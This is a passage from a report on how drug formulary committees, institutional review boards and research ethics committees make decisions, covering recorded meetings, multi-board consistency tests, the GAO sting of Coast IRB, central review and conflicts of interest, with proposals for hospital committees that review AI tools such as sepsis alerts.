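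Committee members may discuss safety only briefly because they have already read about a drug's risks. Spence (2018), in *A Comparison of Major Factors that Affect Hospital Formulary Decision-Making*, surveyed 30 people who had served on the formulary committee at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. Physicians, pharmacists and midlevel providers all ranked the pharmacy staff's evaluation of the evidence as the most important factor in their decisions. If members elsewhere rely as heavily on such an evaluation, they may say little about safety because they accept its findings or because they have failed to question them. A count of spoken segments cannot show which explanation is correct.

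Safety and practical concerns are also hard to separate. Matlala, Gous and colleagues (2020), in *Formulary Management Activities and Practice Implications*, observed a district committee in South Africa that considered intravenous phenytoin, a seizure drug, unsafe for primary care clinics because patients need monitoring while they receive it. This concern involves both safety and logistics, so coders who file such remarks only under logistics will understate how much a committee cares about harm.

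The researchers' expectations may also have influenced the findings. Four of them had helped write *A Prescription for Improving Drug Formulary Decision Making*, which in 2012 called formulary discussions "subjective, unsystematic, and incomplete" and proposed a checklist to improve them. Six of the seven categories in the later study match the checklist's headings. Three sites are too few to represent US hospitals. The study also measured discussion rather than decisions, so it can't show that a longer discussion of safety would have changed the outcome for any of the 24 drugs. The lack of a consistent approach is still worrying, because a committee that takes up topics as they occur to members may miss a drug's main risk.

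Matlala and colleagues found similar informality in a very different health system. They observed 26 meetings of 13 committees in Gauteng province in 2013 and 2014. Committees typically did not use the standard information forms that official guidelines required. Cost was a main consideration at every level of hospital, and members usually judged it by purchase price. One member complained that the committee ignored what the hospital would otherwise spend treating patients' heart failure.

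Committees in Gauteng also tended to handle removals verbally, without a written case, so later members cannot see why a drug was removed. Some approvals were more careful. One committee allowed an eye drop for 20 glaucoma patients a year and asked for feedback on their progress. Matlala and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may have intimidated members. If people prepare better when observed, ordinary meetings are probably less orderly than the ones in the study.

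### What IRBs discuss and what they miss

Federal rules give IRBs a list of criteria for approving a study, so researchers can compare a board's discussion with the list. Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?*, did this with recordings, made between 2006 and 2009, of 20 meetings at ten leading academic medical centres. They read each of the 104 applications, noted which relevant criteria it didn't adequately address, and checked whether the board raised them. This is a fairer test than counting the topics a board discusses, because it doesn't penalise the board for skipping criteria the application had already addressed adequately.

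| Criterion | Reviews that needed to discuss it | Reviews that never mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of subjects | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Comparison of risks and benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring of data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | 55 | 7 (13%) |

Informed consent, by contrast, came up in 102 of the 104 reviews, and boards raised questions or asked for changes in 92. Every member can read and edit a consent form, whatever their training. In *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009), one reviewer told the researchers about imagining their own mother reading the form. Deciding whether a trial's risks are worth taking is much harder. In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*,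 Lidz said that boards often took the benefit for granted because they assumed research is a good thing.

The counts record whether a topic came up, not how long members discussed it. In 2009, the team's early impression was that boards gave most of their attention to minimising risk and to the quality of the research, and less than expected to the wording of consent forms. So the figures don't prove that boards discussed consent at the expense of the other criteria. A topic could also be counted without the board reaching a decision on it. Boards discussed how to minimise risk in 65 of the 82 reviews that needed it, but left the question unresolved in two of those discussions.

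Lidz described the discussions as thoughtful and serious but sometimes incomplete. That is a plausible reading of boards at leading centres nearly two decades ago, though less well-resourced boards may do worse. The criteria that boards missed most often have close counterparts in AI review: whether a tool works for all groups of patients, whether its benefit justifies its errors, and who will monitor the results. An AI committee that exists partly to promote new tools, as the one in Tampa does, could easily take the benefit for granted as well.

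Reviewers sometimes relied on someone else's approval. In the 2009 study, one reviewer said that when a proposal came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, "a lot of really good minds have already looked at this". An AI committee might treat FDA clearance, or a famous hospital's use of a tool, the same way and skip local validation.

### Who speaks and how boards agree

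In recorded IRB meetings at eight leading medical centres, chairs and primary reviewers (the members who take the lead on an application) contributed substantially to discussion, while other members said little. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) suggest in *The Silent Majority* that smaller boards might therefore do the same work with no loss of quality. The recordings are not enough to support this, because counting who speaks does not measure the quality of decisions, and a member who is usually silent may still notice a fatal problem in a study.

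Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, found that community members were seldom primary reviewers and contributed less than others when they were secondary reviewers. They participated much more when they had no assigned role, often by asking what the consent form disclosed. They offered a non-scientist's view of the study more than they represented a community. A patient on an AI committee might similarly help judge what the hospital tells patients about a tool, but including one patient would not amount to consulting the public.

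An attendance list can't show whether the members present have any influence. *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, a book chapter on the quality of IRBs, recommends checking minutes or recordings for voices that are systematically absent and asking members in a survey whether they feel heard.

In *Behind Closed Doors*, the sociologist Laura Stark (2011) drew on a year of observing three IRBs to look more closely at how members persuade one another. She told Inside Higher Ed that six boards had at first refused to let her observe and record them, and she considered the three that agreed unusually open. Members of those three boards typically arrived with real disagreements and left in agreement. Votes were almost always unanimous, and the sharpest dissent she saw was an abstention.

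Members backed their opinions with facts (such as a published failure rate), personal experience or professional experience. Professional experience tended to be the most persuasive, according to Stark's *The Curious Case of IRB Voting* (2012). Deferring to experience is often reasonable, but on an AI committee the person who knows most about a model may be the one who built it or asked for it. A recusal rule that requires members with a conflict of interest to leave both the discussion and the vote would prevent that person from settling the matter.

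Stark also found that boards reason from their own past cases, comparing each new study with earlier ones and applying the remedies that worked. This helps a board keep its decisions consistent, although boards with different histories can reach different conclusions about the same proposal. The approach works less well for new kinds of proposals. A committee that has reviewed only sepsis alerts might ask a vendor of note-writing software about false alarms but forget to ask about invented diagnoses.

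Board members even took spelling mistakes as a sign that a researcher was careless. Stark explains that they were trying to judge whether they could trust the person to get doses right. Checking for spelling mistakes would be of little use on a company's dossier, since professional writers can make a poor model look well documented.

### What influences adoption besides the evidence

Committees meet inside organisations that reward some decisions more than others. *Determinants of HMO Formulary Adoption Decisions* (Dranove, Hughes and Shanley, 2003) examined this in health maintenance organisations (HMOs), a type of US health plan. The researchers surveyed the pharmacy directors of 75 plans that made their own formularies and received 41 usable replies. Each director reported which of seven popular new drugs the plan listed. About 80% of plans listed the allergy drug Allegra, while 39% listed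 the blood pressure drug Diovan.

The researchers compared adoption of the same drug across plans, so that differences between drugs would not distort the results. Several features of a plan affected its decisions, including its non-profit status, the size and make-up of its formulary committee, its relationships with drug makers and its pharmacy director's incentives. The researchers had reasoned beforehand that a director judged on the drug budget might resist an expensive drug even if it saved the plan money elsewhere.

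The study is a limited guide for hospitals because it covers insurers, relies on directors' answers, and deliberately used drugs on which plans disagreed. That choice of drugs probably exaggerates how much formularies differ overall. Still, the study suggests that a hospital should look at how it rewards the people who run its AI committee. A chair whose annual review depends on how many tools go live has a reason to approve them, even if the committee follows its form carefully.

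### Structured and free discussion

A checklist could help committees avoid missing questions, but free discussion lets members bring in local knowledge. Jenkings and Barber (2004), in *What constitutes evidence in hospital new drug decision making?*, observed and taped the drug committees of two general hospitals in the UK. Debate usually began with the trials and moved on to cost. This was often not enough to reach a decision the hospital could carry out, so members used what they knew locally to estimate what would happen if they approved the drug. They considered how doctors already prescribed it, what other hospitals had decided, how much patients wanted it and how actively the company was promoting it.

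Some of this knowledge is valuable and could easily be missing from a standard form. For example, a nurse may know that a ward has nobody free to answer alerts at night, which would make an accurate sepsis alert useless there. But in the same discussions, committee members gave weight to clinicians' excitement and the applicant's personality, which are poor reasons to approve a drug.

Members nonetheless explained their decisions in scientific terms. Stark likewise observed that IRB records portray the board as a single actor, which hides how its members came to agree. Someone who audits a committee from its minutes will therefore see a more orderly process than the one that took place.

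How evidence is presented also affects the discussion. Jenkings and Barber (2006), in *Same evidence, different meanings*, followed two committees as they considered clopidogrel, a drug that helps prevent blood clots. The committees discussed the same clinical study differently, partly because of local concerns and partly because members encountered it in different formats. An AI committee that sees only a vendor's slides may have a different discussion from one that reads the full validation report.

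A checklist can include questions that require local knowledge. *A Prescription for Improving Drug Formulary Decision Making* contains 48 questions in six groups, including how likely the hospital's own staff are to carry out the monitoring a drug needs. Its developers did not expect a committee to answer every question in a meeting. They suggested that a pharmacist do much of the work beforehand, and that members treat an unanswered question as a reason for caution. The checklist also places the burden of proof on whoever wants the drug.

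There is little evidence that such tools improve decisions. Two public hospitals found the checklist useful, but its developers acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated its effect on decisions or patients. They also warned that it might take up too much staff time, keep out drugs that later prove valuable, or antagonise clinicians.

Panels that write clinical guidelines have more experience with structured discussion. *The GRADE evidence-to-decision framework* reports on 15 panels that used a standard template to record their judgements. The methodologists who took part were generally positive, but thought the sections on patients' values and on balancing benefits against harms needed more work. IRBs also struggled to weigh risks against benefits, so a heading on a form may not make that judgement much easier. *Expanding the evidence base for global recommendations on health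 systems* describes a similar template that helped a panel cover the key considerations and focus its limited time, but required considerable preparation. Both papers report the impressions of people who used the templates, and neither compares structured panels with unstructured ones.

### A fixed order of questions for AI review

These studies observed drug committees, research boards and guideline panels, so applying them to AI committees involves some guesswork. The case for a fixed order of questions is still good, because the omissions are well documented and the remedy is cheap. Lidz proposed that an IRB chair keep a list and make sure the board decides each item before moving on. For a sepsis alert, the list could run as follows:

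1. What problem does the alert address, and what would it add to current practice?
2. How accurate was it on this hospital's patients, including each major group of them?
3. Which patients did it miss or wrongly flag, and what could happen to them?
4. Who will respond to it on each ward, including at night?
5. Who will monitor it, and what result would make the hospital switch it off?
6. Is the benefit worth the errors, the staff time and the price?

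The committee should give the third question its own place on the agenda, before practical matters and cost use up the time. It should look at individual failures as well as failure rates. For the alert, members could read the records of several patients whose sepsis it missed during a silent trial. For a note-writing tool, they could compare the worst drafts with what the doctor and patient said. Because assigned reviewers do so much of the talking, the chair should ask one member who did not request the tool to present these cases.

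Staff can settle routine items before the meeting, as Lidz suggested for IRBs, if the chair checks their work. The committee can use the time saved for an open discussion after the listed questions. In that discussion, the chair asks the nurses and doctors who would use the tool what the list leaves out. The minutes should record disagreements and unanswered questions along with the vote. The committee could also record a few meetings a year and check them against its own list, as the developers of the drug checklist proposed for formulary committees.

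## Tests that send the same proposal to many boards

Recordings of a meeting show how one board reached its decision, but not whether another board would have decided differently. To find that out, researchers compare what many boards do with the same proposal. Because the proposal is the same, any difference in outcome comes from the boards and their circumstances. Most of these comparisons are by-products of other research. A team that needs approval at dozens of hospitals keeps the correspondence and counts the results. A few comparisons are deliberate experiments, and in some of those the researchers plant flaws in the proposal to see which boards notice them.

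### One low-risk study at 43 hospitals

For *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), Green, Lowery and colleagues asked 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) sites to approve the same low-risk study. The study observed how well care for type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure followed guidelines. One site exempted it from review, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 required full board review, and one rejected it.

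A simple measure of agreement is the chance that two sites picked at random chose the same route. The 43 sites form 43 × 42 ÷ 2 = 903 pairs. The 31 full-review sites form 465 matching pairs, and the 10 expedited sites form 45. The site that exempted the study and the site that rejected it match no other site. So 510 of the 903 pairs, or 56%, chose the same route.

Differences in law can explain little of this disagreement, because all the sites belong to one federal health system. The sites probably agreed much more about the outcome than about the route of review. If all 42 sites that did not reject the study let it go ahead, 861 of the 903 pairs of sites (95%) agreed to allow it. The route still matters, because reviewing a harmless study at a full board meeting leaves less time for dangerous ones.

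The 56% figure does not show whether the sites judged this study on its details or followed a habit. If each site had ignored the proposal and chosen a route at random, with a 31 in 43 chance of full review, 10 in 43 of expedited review, and 1 in 43 each of exemption and rejection, about 57% of pairs would have matched. To distinguish judgement from habit, researchers would need to send the same boards at least two proposals, one riskier than the other.

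### How much other boards agree

*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes how 14 US hospitals reviewed the same improvement study. Nurses noted operational failures on pocket cards during their shifts, and the study involved no contact with patients. Twelve hospitals approved it by expedited review, and two sent it to the full board. One of the 12 accepted the approval of the university that coordinated the study. The paper's table shows that 12 hospitals required written consent, though its abstract gives 11.

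The coordinators sent every hospital a completed set of forms based on an application that one board had already approved. The hospitals' researchers took 45 business days to submit the forms, and approval then took an average of 14, so most of the delay came before the boards received them. Patel and colleagues credit the forms with much of the consistency, which is plausible, but they had no comparison group without the forms.

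In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), the UK researchers Gale, Hyde and Modi sent 12 committees the same harder proposal, a plan to compare two common ways of feeding premature babies during blood transfusions. The committees had agreed to take part in a test but did not know which application it was. Nine approved the trial. The other three rejected it because it would enrol babies unless their parents opted out, which these committees considered invalid consent.

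England's Health Research Authority runs similar exercises openly, by circulating a real application among its committees. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two of them. One was a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections, and the other concerned a "safer sleep box" for babies who share their parents' bed. An American example comes from McWilliams and colleagues (2003), who took a genetic study of cystic fibrosis to 31 boards. Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, summarise its results. The pair calculation gives these figures for all six proposals:

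| Test | Outcomes | Pairs that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues, 43 VA sites | 31 full review, 10 expedited, 1 exempt, 1 rejected | 56% |
| McWilliams and colleagues, 31 boards | 24 full review, 7 expedited | 64% |
| Patel and colleagues, 14 hospitals | 12 expedited, 2 full review | 74% |
| Gale and colleagues, 12 committees | 9 approved, 3 rejected | 59% |
| Trace and Kolstoe, herbal medicine, 15 committees | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
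| Trace and Kolstoe, sleep box, 20 committees | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |

The result for herbal medicine looks very poor, since committees that tossed a coin between two outcomes would agree about half the time, but it probably exaggerates the problem. In the English exercises, the committees could not question the researchers, and a committee with an unanswered worry may reject a study it would otherwise have approved. In the test by Gale and colleagues, 11 committees asked for written answers, and nine of them then approved the trial. However, those committees were volunteers, and 61 of the 88 invited had declined.

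Committees differed even more in their reasons. The 15 that reviewed the herbal trial raised 130 distinct themes, but only eight of these came up in more than half of the committees' reviews. Trace and Kolstoe scored each committee by the share of its themes that most of the other committees also raised. The average was 0.23 for the herbal trial, 0.35 for the sleep box and 0.32 for the trial in premature babies. A researcher who answered every point from one committee would have dealt mainly with points that most other committees had not raised. Many of these were requests to reword the information sheet.

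However, the score rewards conformity, so a committee would lose marks for being the only one to spot a fatal flaw. The score also depends on the minutes, which varied widely in quality.

### Reasonable differences and noise

Some differences between boards are reasonable. A board may know that its hospital has no night staff for a procedure, or its country's law may require an extra step. Other differences are noise, because they depend on who read the application. A useful check is to ask the board for its reason and see whether it is based on a fact about that hospital, its patients or its law.

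*How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) describes the approval of CENTER-TBI, a brain injury study that only observed patients, though it also collected scans and blood samples. Sixty-six hospitals in 18 countries applied, and no board rejected the study. The median time to approval was 114 days, but two hospitals, in Serbia and Romania, got approval in one day, and one in the UK waited 535 days. National rules account for part of this variation. Fourteen countries classed the study as observational, while France and Hungary classed it as interventional. In five countries a single approval covered every hospital, so there were fewer separate boards than the title suggests.

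Other delays are harder to justify. When 68 US hospitals reviewed the same study, approval took between one day and 303 days, according to *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*. Expedited review took longer than full-board review, with a median of 30 days compared with 25. Approval time seems to have depended more on how each office handled its paperwork than on the risk to patients.

The committees disagreed about whether opt-out consent is valid in principle, and the answer must be the same for a trial in Leeds as for the same trial in Bristol. A common ruling would settle the question better than 12 separate votes, so Gale and colleagues ask for guidance. Boards in the United States also treat similar studies differently when the subject is an institution rather than individuals, because federal regulations do not specify what review such studies need (Chodos and Lee, 2015, *Journalists,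 district attorneys and researchers*). AI committees share even fewer rules than IRBs, so they will probably disagree at least as much.

Agreement also doesn't prove that boards are right. Stark (2013) describes a trial in premature babies that 23 boards approved for 22 research sites. The federal Office for Human Research Protections later faulted all 23 approvals. If the office was correct, a study of consistency would have given these boards a perfect score even though they all made the same mistake.

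### Proposals with planted flaws

Testers can plant a flaw in a proposal so that they have a right answer to compare with each board's decision. The method dates back to at least 1982, when Goldman and Katz reported in *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* that they had sent deliberately flawed protocols to IRBs. The best-documented case is an undercover investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. Kutz (2009) presented the results to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

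GAO's investigators invented a medical device company and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk products. The investigators wrote a vague protocol from material on the internet, forged a researcher's CV and medical licence, and falsely stated that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. They then applied to three independent boards, which are private and have no tie to the organisation doing the research.

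Two boards saw the danger. One noticed that the protocol mentioned animal tests and asked for the results. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and one of its members later called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators could not answer the boards' questions and withdrew.

The third board, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved the study by seven votes to none. In its minutes, it described the device as "probably very safe" and recorded that no risk assessment was necessary because the FDA had cleared it. Nobody at Coast looked for the clearance in the FDA's online database, where a quick search would have found no record of it. The board didn't ask for the animal results either, but it did ask the company to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level. Lidz and colleagues recorded a milder form of the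 same focus on consent over risk.

None of the three boards questioned the forged CV and licence. Even the careful ones, which examined the science closely, took the applicant's identity on trust. GAO had also registered a fake IRB with HHS and used it to obtain a federal "assurance", a promise to follow the research rules, for the fake company. HHS did not check the facts in these applications, yet staff at one of the boards that refused the device said the assurance number had made the company more credible.

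The test can't show how common such failures are, because GAO tried only three boards and picked them for having less burdensome initial paperwork than others. But it shows that a board can follow its procedure, with a full meeting, minutes and a vote, and still approve a dangerous product based on one false sentence.

Coast agreed to review no new studies of FDA-regulated products and to enroll no new subjects in ongoing ones, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009). It was overseeing about 300 studies by some 3,000 investigators. The FDA had no specific evidence that any of these studies lacked adequate protection and let them continue for people already enrolled. Two weeks later, Koustas reported in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (2009) that the company was shutting down. According to ProPublica, Coast said it had thought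 its members' professional credentials protected the system and admitted that it had been mistaken.

Another board was deceived after Coast was exposed. In a letter to Essex IRB, a commercial board in New Jersey, FDA (2011) wrote that a fictitious sponsor had sent several boards a real protocol that another company had already completed. Essex approved a fictitious investigator to carry it out. The investigator had the same name and address as one in the GAO operation two years earlier, according to CenterWatch's *Essex scolded by FDA after phony clinical trial sponsor*. Because the protocol was genuine, this mainly tested whether the board would check who was applying.

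### One central review or many local ones

If dozens of boards repeat the same work and mostly reach the same result, one good review could replace all of theirs. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002) made this case for cancer research, citing federal inspectors who had concluded that boards had to "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". The think tank IFP adds that a board that sees hundreds of similar protocols learns their common pitfalls, while a hospital's own board may see a given type of complex trial once a year.

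US policy has moved toward single-board review of multi-site research. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a federal audit of IRB oversight, reports that the National Institutes of Health announced in 2016 that it expected a single board to review each multi-site study it funds. In 2020, single-board review became mandatory for research that HHS supports at more than one institution. In 2022, the FDA was considering how a similar requirement could apply to the research it regulates.

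Central review is not always faster. In CENTER-TBI, hospitals that needed only a local board's approval waited a median of 50 days, and those under central review waited 138. The longest waits came from doing the work twice:

| How a hospital obtained approval | Median days |
|---|---|
| Local board only | 50 |
| Central approval valid for the whole country | 98 |
| Central approval, then a brief local check, mainly of feasibility | 104 |
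| Central approval, then a second full review locally | 189 |

Timmers and colleagues compared different countries, so other differences between their systems may explain part of the gap. Still, a brief local check seems to add little delay to a central review, while a second full review roughly doubles the wait.

The case for local boards is that they can use their judgement and know things outsiders can't, such as whether a ward can carry out the monitoring a study needs. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* compares ethics review with criminal sentencing. Discretion lets decision-makers consider some morally relevant facts that strict rules exclude, but it makes their decisions less consistent. This is a good reason to leave a board some discretion, but it would not justify sending the same low-risk study through three different review routes.

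A central board's mistakes can also spread further. A careless hospital board endangers patients at one hospital, but Coast's approvals reached thousands of investigators. GAO reports that some policymakers also worry about the profit motive, since an independent board earns more by reviewing more studies. Having several boards review the same study gives some protection against both problems, provided the boards are separate.

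Kästner and colleagues show how easily that independence can weaken. They submitted two studies to 35 boards in Germany and Austria, but only after the board at each study's coordinating centre had approved it. Those two boards asked for 19 and 15 changes, while no later board asked for more than 10. Four of the later boards accepted an earlier decision without reviewing the study. Because neither study contained a planted flaw, nobody can tell whether the first boards had removed the real problems or the later ones relied on the first boards' reviews and looked less closely.

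People who work in a fragmented review system may not want to centralise it fully. In a survey reported in *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, only 21% of researchers and 31% of committee members wanted to keep separate reviews at every site, but just 22% and 16% respectively favoured regional or national committees. Others preferred to designate one committee or hold a joint review. *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?*, from the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics, notes that critics of central review point to a lack of data on its supposed benefits.

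### Dividing the review of a vendor's model

Hospitals that buy the same sepsis alert are in much the same position as hospitals that join the same trial. If 30 AI committees each read the vendor's dossier from the beginning, they will repeat a good deal of work, and some will miss what others catch. The British and Dutch arrangement in CENTER-TBI, with one thorough central review followed by a short local one, is a sensible starting point. The local part has to be larger for AI than for an observational study, because a model's accuracy can change from one hospital to the next. The work could be divided as follows:

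| Question | Shared review | Each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| What is the product? | Confirm the version, intended use and regulatory status from original records | Check that the installed version and planned use match |
| Is it accurate? | Examine the vendor's studies and ask for missing data | Run local validation, including results for major patient groups |
| When should it alert? | Report results at several thresholds | Choose a threshold that staff can handle |
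| Who acts on it? | Collect the procedures that other hospitals use | Name the staff who respond on each ward and shift |
| What if it fails? | Pass failures and software changes on to all hospitals | Monitor performance and keep the power to switch it off |

Hospitals could begin cheaply by sharing forms, as Patel and colleagues did. One hospital could complete a full application for the alert and give the others its text, test plan and analysis code. Small hospitals without a data scientist would benefit most, because they could run a test they might not have been able to design. The hospitals should pay for the shared review themselves, because a reviewer whose income depends on vendors has a reason to be lenient.

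Sharing also makes it tempting to defer, as some of the German and Austrian boards may have done. The shared report should therefore state what its reviewers did not test, and each committee should see its own hospital's results before it votes. If two hospitals then reach different decisions, they can compare reasons. A hospital has a good local reason to object if its night staff cannot answer 40 more alerts, but an objection that the vendor's study is too weak applies everywhere, and the hospitals should settle it together.

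### Testing a committee with a flawed dossier

An AI committee could run a small version of the GAO test on itself by including a proposal with planted flaws among those it reviews. The evidence comes from research boards, and it shows that such tests can expose failures but doesn't show that they improve a committee. Still, a test would take little effort, and it could reveal that a committee approves whatever looks official, which the minutes alone would not show.

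Someone outside the committee, such as the head of quality improvement, would write a realistic application for an invented sepsis alert and plant one serious flaw in it. Suitable flaws include:

- The dossier states that the FDA has cleared the alert, but the FDA's database has no record of it.
- The vendor tested version 2 and is selling version 3.
- The alert uses an order for antibiotics as one of its inputs, so it mostly flags patients whose doctors already suspect an infection.
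- The vendor bases its promised positive predictive value on wards where sepsis is five times as common as at this hospital.

The false clearance tests whether anyone compares a claim with its source, a check that takes minutes, while the other flaws test whether members understand the evidence. A committee may do one well and the other poorly, as the two careful boards in the GAO test did.

Members should agree in advance that a test may come during the year, without knowing when. Gale and colleagues used this arrangement. It avoids a problem in the open English exercises, where some committees seemed to overcompensate and others said oddly little. The chief executive and the IT department should know about the test so nobody buys or installs the product.

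The tester should also give the committee a sound dossier to review under the same conditions. A committee that rejects everything would reject every flawed dossier and still be useless, like a sepsis alert that flags every patient. The tester should record whether anyone noticed the flaw, whether the committee asked for the missing evidence, and whether the vote reflected the answer, because a member may raise a problem that the group then forgets.

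A single test proves little, because a committee that catches only half of the flaws planted in test applications still has an even chance of passing. If it faced four separate flaws, it would catch all of them only about one time in 16. Few committees have time for many invented applications, so hospitals should share the applications as well as the results. If ten committees review the same flawed application and eight miss the flaw, the likely remedy is a better form or shared training. If only one misses it, that committee should look at its own staffing, workload and habits.

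## Payment records and surveys on conflicts of interest

A committee that reads a dossier carefully can still make a biased decision if someone involved stands to gain from it. The conflict of interest may lie with the clinician who requests a product, the members who vote on it, or the hospital itself, if it owns part of the company or earns money from the product's use. Researchers have studied conflicts among clinicians and committee members mostly through surveys and payment records, while the evidence on hospitals consists mainly of individual cases.

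### Applicants

Requests to add a drug to a hospital formulary are easy to study because each is recorded with a doctor's name. In *Physicians Behavior and Their Interactions With Drug Companies*, Chren and Landefeld (1994) identified all 40 physicians who made such requests at a university hospital between January 1989 and October 1990. They randomly selected 80 other physicians who had made no request, and surveyed both groups about their dealings with drug companies. Of the 120 physicians, 105 replied.

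Physicians who had accepted a company's money were far more likely than others to have requested that company's drugs. Their odds of having done so were 19.2 times those of other physicians (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 156.9), where the odds are the number who made a request divided by the number who did not.

The interval is so wide because very few physicians fell into at least one of the groups. In an invented example, 8 of 35 requesters had taken money from the company concerned, against 1 of 70 other physicians. The odds are 8/27 and 1/69, and their ratio is about 20, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 171, close to the published one. If a second physician in the comparison group had taken money, the ratio would drop to about 10. The real link could be modest or enormous, though chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

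Other results from the survey are more precise. Physicians who had met a company's sales representatives were more likely to have requested its drugs, with an odds ratio of 13.2 and a confidence interval of 4.8 to 36.3. Chren and Landefeld then examined whether physicians favoured the companies they dealt with over other companies. The odds ratio was 4.9 for meetings but only 1.7 for money, and the confidence interval for money extended down to 1.0, the value that means no association. The odds ratio of 19.2 should therefore be quoted together with the 1.7.

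These figures do not prove that money or meetings caused the requests. A company has good reason to invite a specialist who already likes its drug to speak at a symposium, and a doctor who helped to run the trials may request the drug because she has seen it work. The links remained after Chren and Landefeld adjusted for other differences between the physicians, but this adjustment cannot establish whether the ties or the preference for the drug came first. The study also covers only one hospital, more than 30 years ago. The direction of cause matters less to a committee than to a scientist. If applicants tend to have ties to the manufacturer, for whatever reason, someone without those ties should check the application.

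Company staff sometimes write the application themselves. For *There are ways drug companies will get into DTC decisions*, Parker, Bennett and colleagues interviewed 29 current or recent members of formulary committees in New South Wales, Australia, where they are called drug and therapeutics committees (DTCs), in 2019. Policy required a senior doctor to start each application. Some members said that company staff routinely started or completed the form and found a clinician to sign it, and that the clinician didn't disclose this help even when the form included a question about it. Committees with enough staff searched the literature themselves and sometimes found that the applicant had left out major studies. Others lacked the time and relied on the papers the applicant supplied.

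Drugs could also reach patients without any application. Most members said free samples had to go through the pharmacy, yet most also knew of representatives who gave them directly to doctors or nurses. Companies supplied other drugs free or cheaply under access programmes, and some members thought a committee would be more willing to approve a drug it had repeatedly seen supplied this way. A free pilot of an AI tool could have the same effect, because a ward may come to depend on the tool before the committee reviews it.

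Interviews like these show that something happens, but not how often. The advisory group that helped recruit the members was already worried about company influence, so people who shared that worry may have been more willing to talk.

### Voting members

Drug and device makers must report many of their payments to US doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes them in a database called Open Payments. State drug committees for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, advise on which drugs doctors can usually prescribe without prior approval. According to the database, 88 (34%) of the 261 physicians on these committees in 2021 had received payments in 2020, worth about $1.1 million in all. On 12 of the 47 committees, most of the physicians had been paid.

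Research funding made up 87% of the money but only about a fifth of the payments. The other 1,260 or so payments totalled some $145,000, or around $115 each. Parker and colleagues cite research that links even gifts as small as a lunch to more prescribing of brand-name drugs. The payment records do not include votes, so they cannot show whether paid members favoured the companies that paid them. They also omitted pharmacists and nurses, who sit on many of these committees.

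The rules for handling such ties were often weak. Nicole Nguyen and Lisa Bero obtained the conflict policies of 27 Medicaid programmes, according to Medical Xpress' *Study examines Medicaid drug selection committees, potential conflicts of interest* (2013). Eighteen used disclosure, 14 expected members to recuse themselves, and only four banned any relationships with industry. They recommended that a policy be public, state exactly what members must disclose, apply to all members equally, go beyond disclosure and name someone to enforce it.

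Federal inspectors found similar problems in the committees that choose drugs for Medicare's private prescription plans. In 2013, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Gaps in Oversight of Conflicts of Interest in Medicare Prescription Drug Decisions* reported that most of these committees defined conflicts narrowly and that many let members judge and manage their own conflicts. The law requires each committee to have at least one physician and one pharmacist with no ties to the plan or to drug makers, but the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, was not adequately checking whether committees complied. The inspectors' page still lists three of their recommendations as unimplemented, including the one on checking compliance with this rule.

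IRBs have had the same trouble. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Policies regarding IRB members' industry contacts often lacking*, Christine Vogeli, Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed the chairs of IRBs at 107 US medical schools and research hospitals. Nearly three-quarters of the chairs said their board had a set process for disclosing ties to industry, and 68% said it had a written definition of a conflict. Every chair who had dealt with a conflict in the past year said no conflicted member had voted on the study. But in a survey of IRB members published in 2006, a third of respondents said they had voted at least once on a study in which they had a conflict.

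Both answers could be true, because the chairs were describing one year while the members could look back further, and boards may have improved in between. It is also unclear from the article whether the third refers to all members or only to those who had faced a conflict. Still, a chair can count only the conflicts that members reveal, so the members' answers are probably the better guide to how often it happened.

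### When the hospital has a stake

Recusal can address a committee member's shares in a company, but not the hospital's, because the remaining members all work for the shareholder. Medical Xpress' *Gaps exist for adopting conflicts of interest policies among medical schools* (2008) calls this an institutional conflict of interest, a term that also covers the holdings of senior officials. In the survey it describes, at least two-thirds of US medical schools had rules on their officials' interests, but only a minority had rules on the school's own. Scientific American noted at the time that there were no data on whether this gap was damaging research.

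#### The Gelsinger case

Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in September 1999, four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania infused a modified virus into an artery leading to his liver. He had a mild form of a rare metabolic disorder. The trial tested only the safety of the gene therapy, so nobody expected it to help him.

Steinbrook reports in *The Gelsinger Case* that James Wilson directed the university's gene therapy institute, sponsored the trial and had helped to found Genovo, the company with the rights to market his discoveries. By 1999 Wilson and his family held 30% of Genovo and the university held 3.2%. Genovo paid the institute more than $4 million a year.

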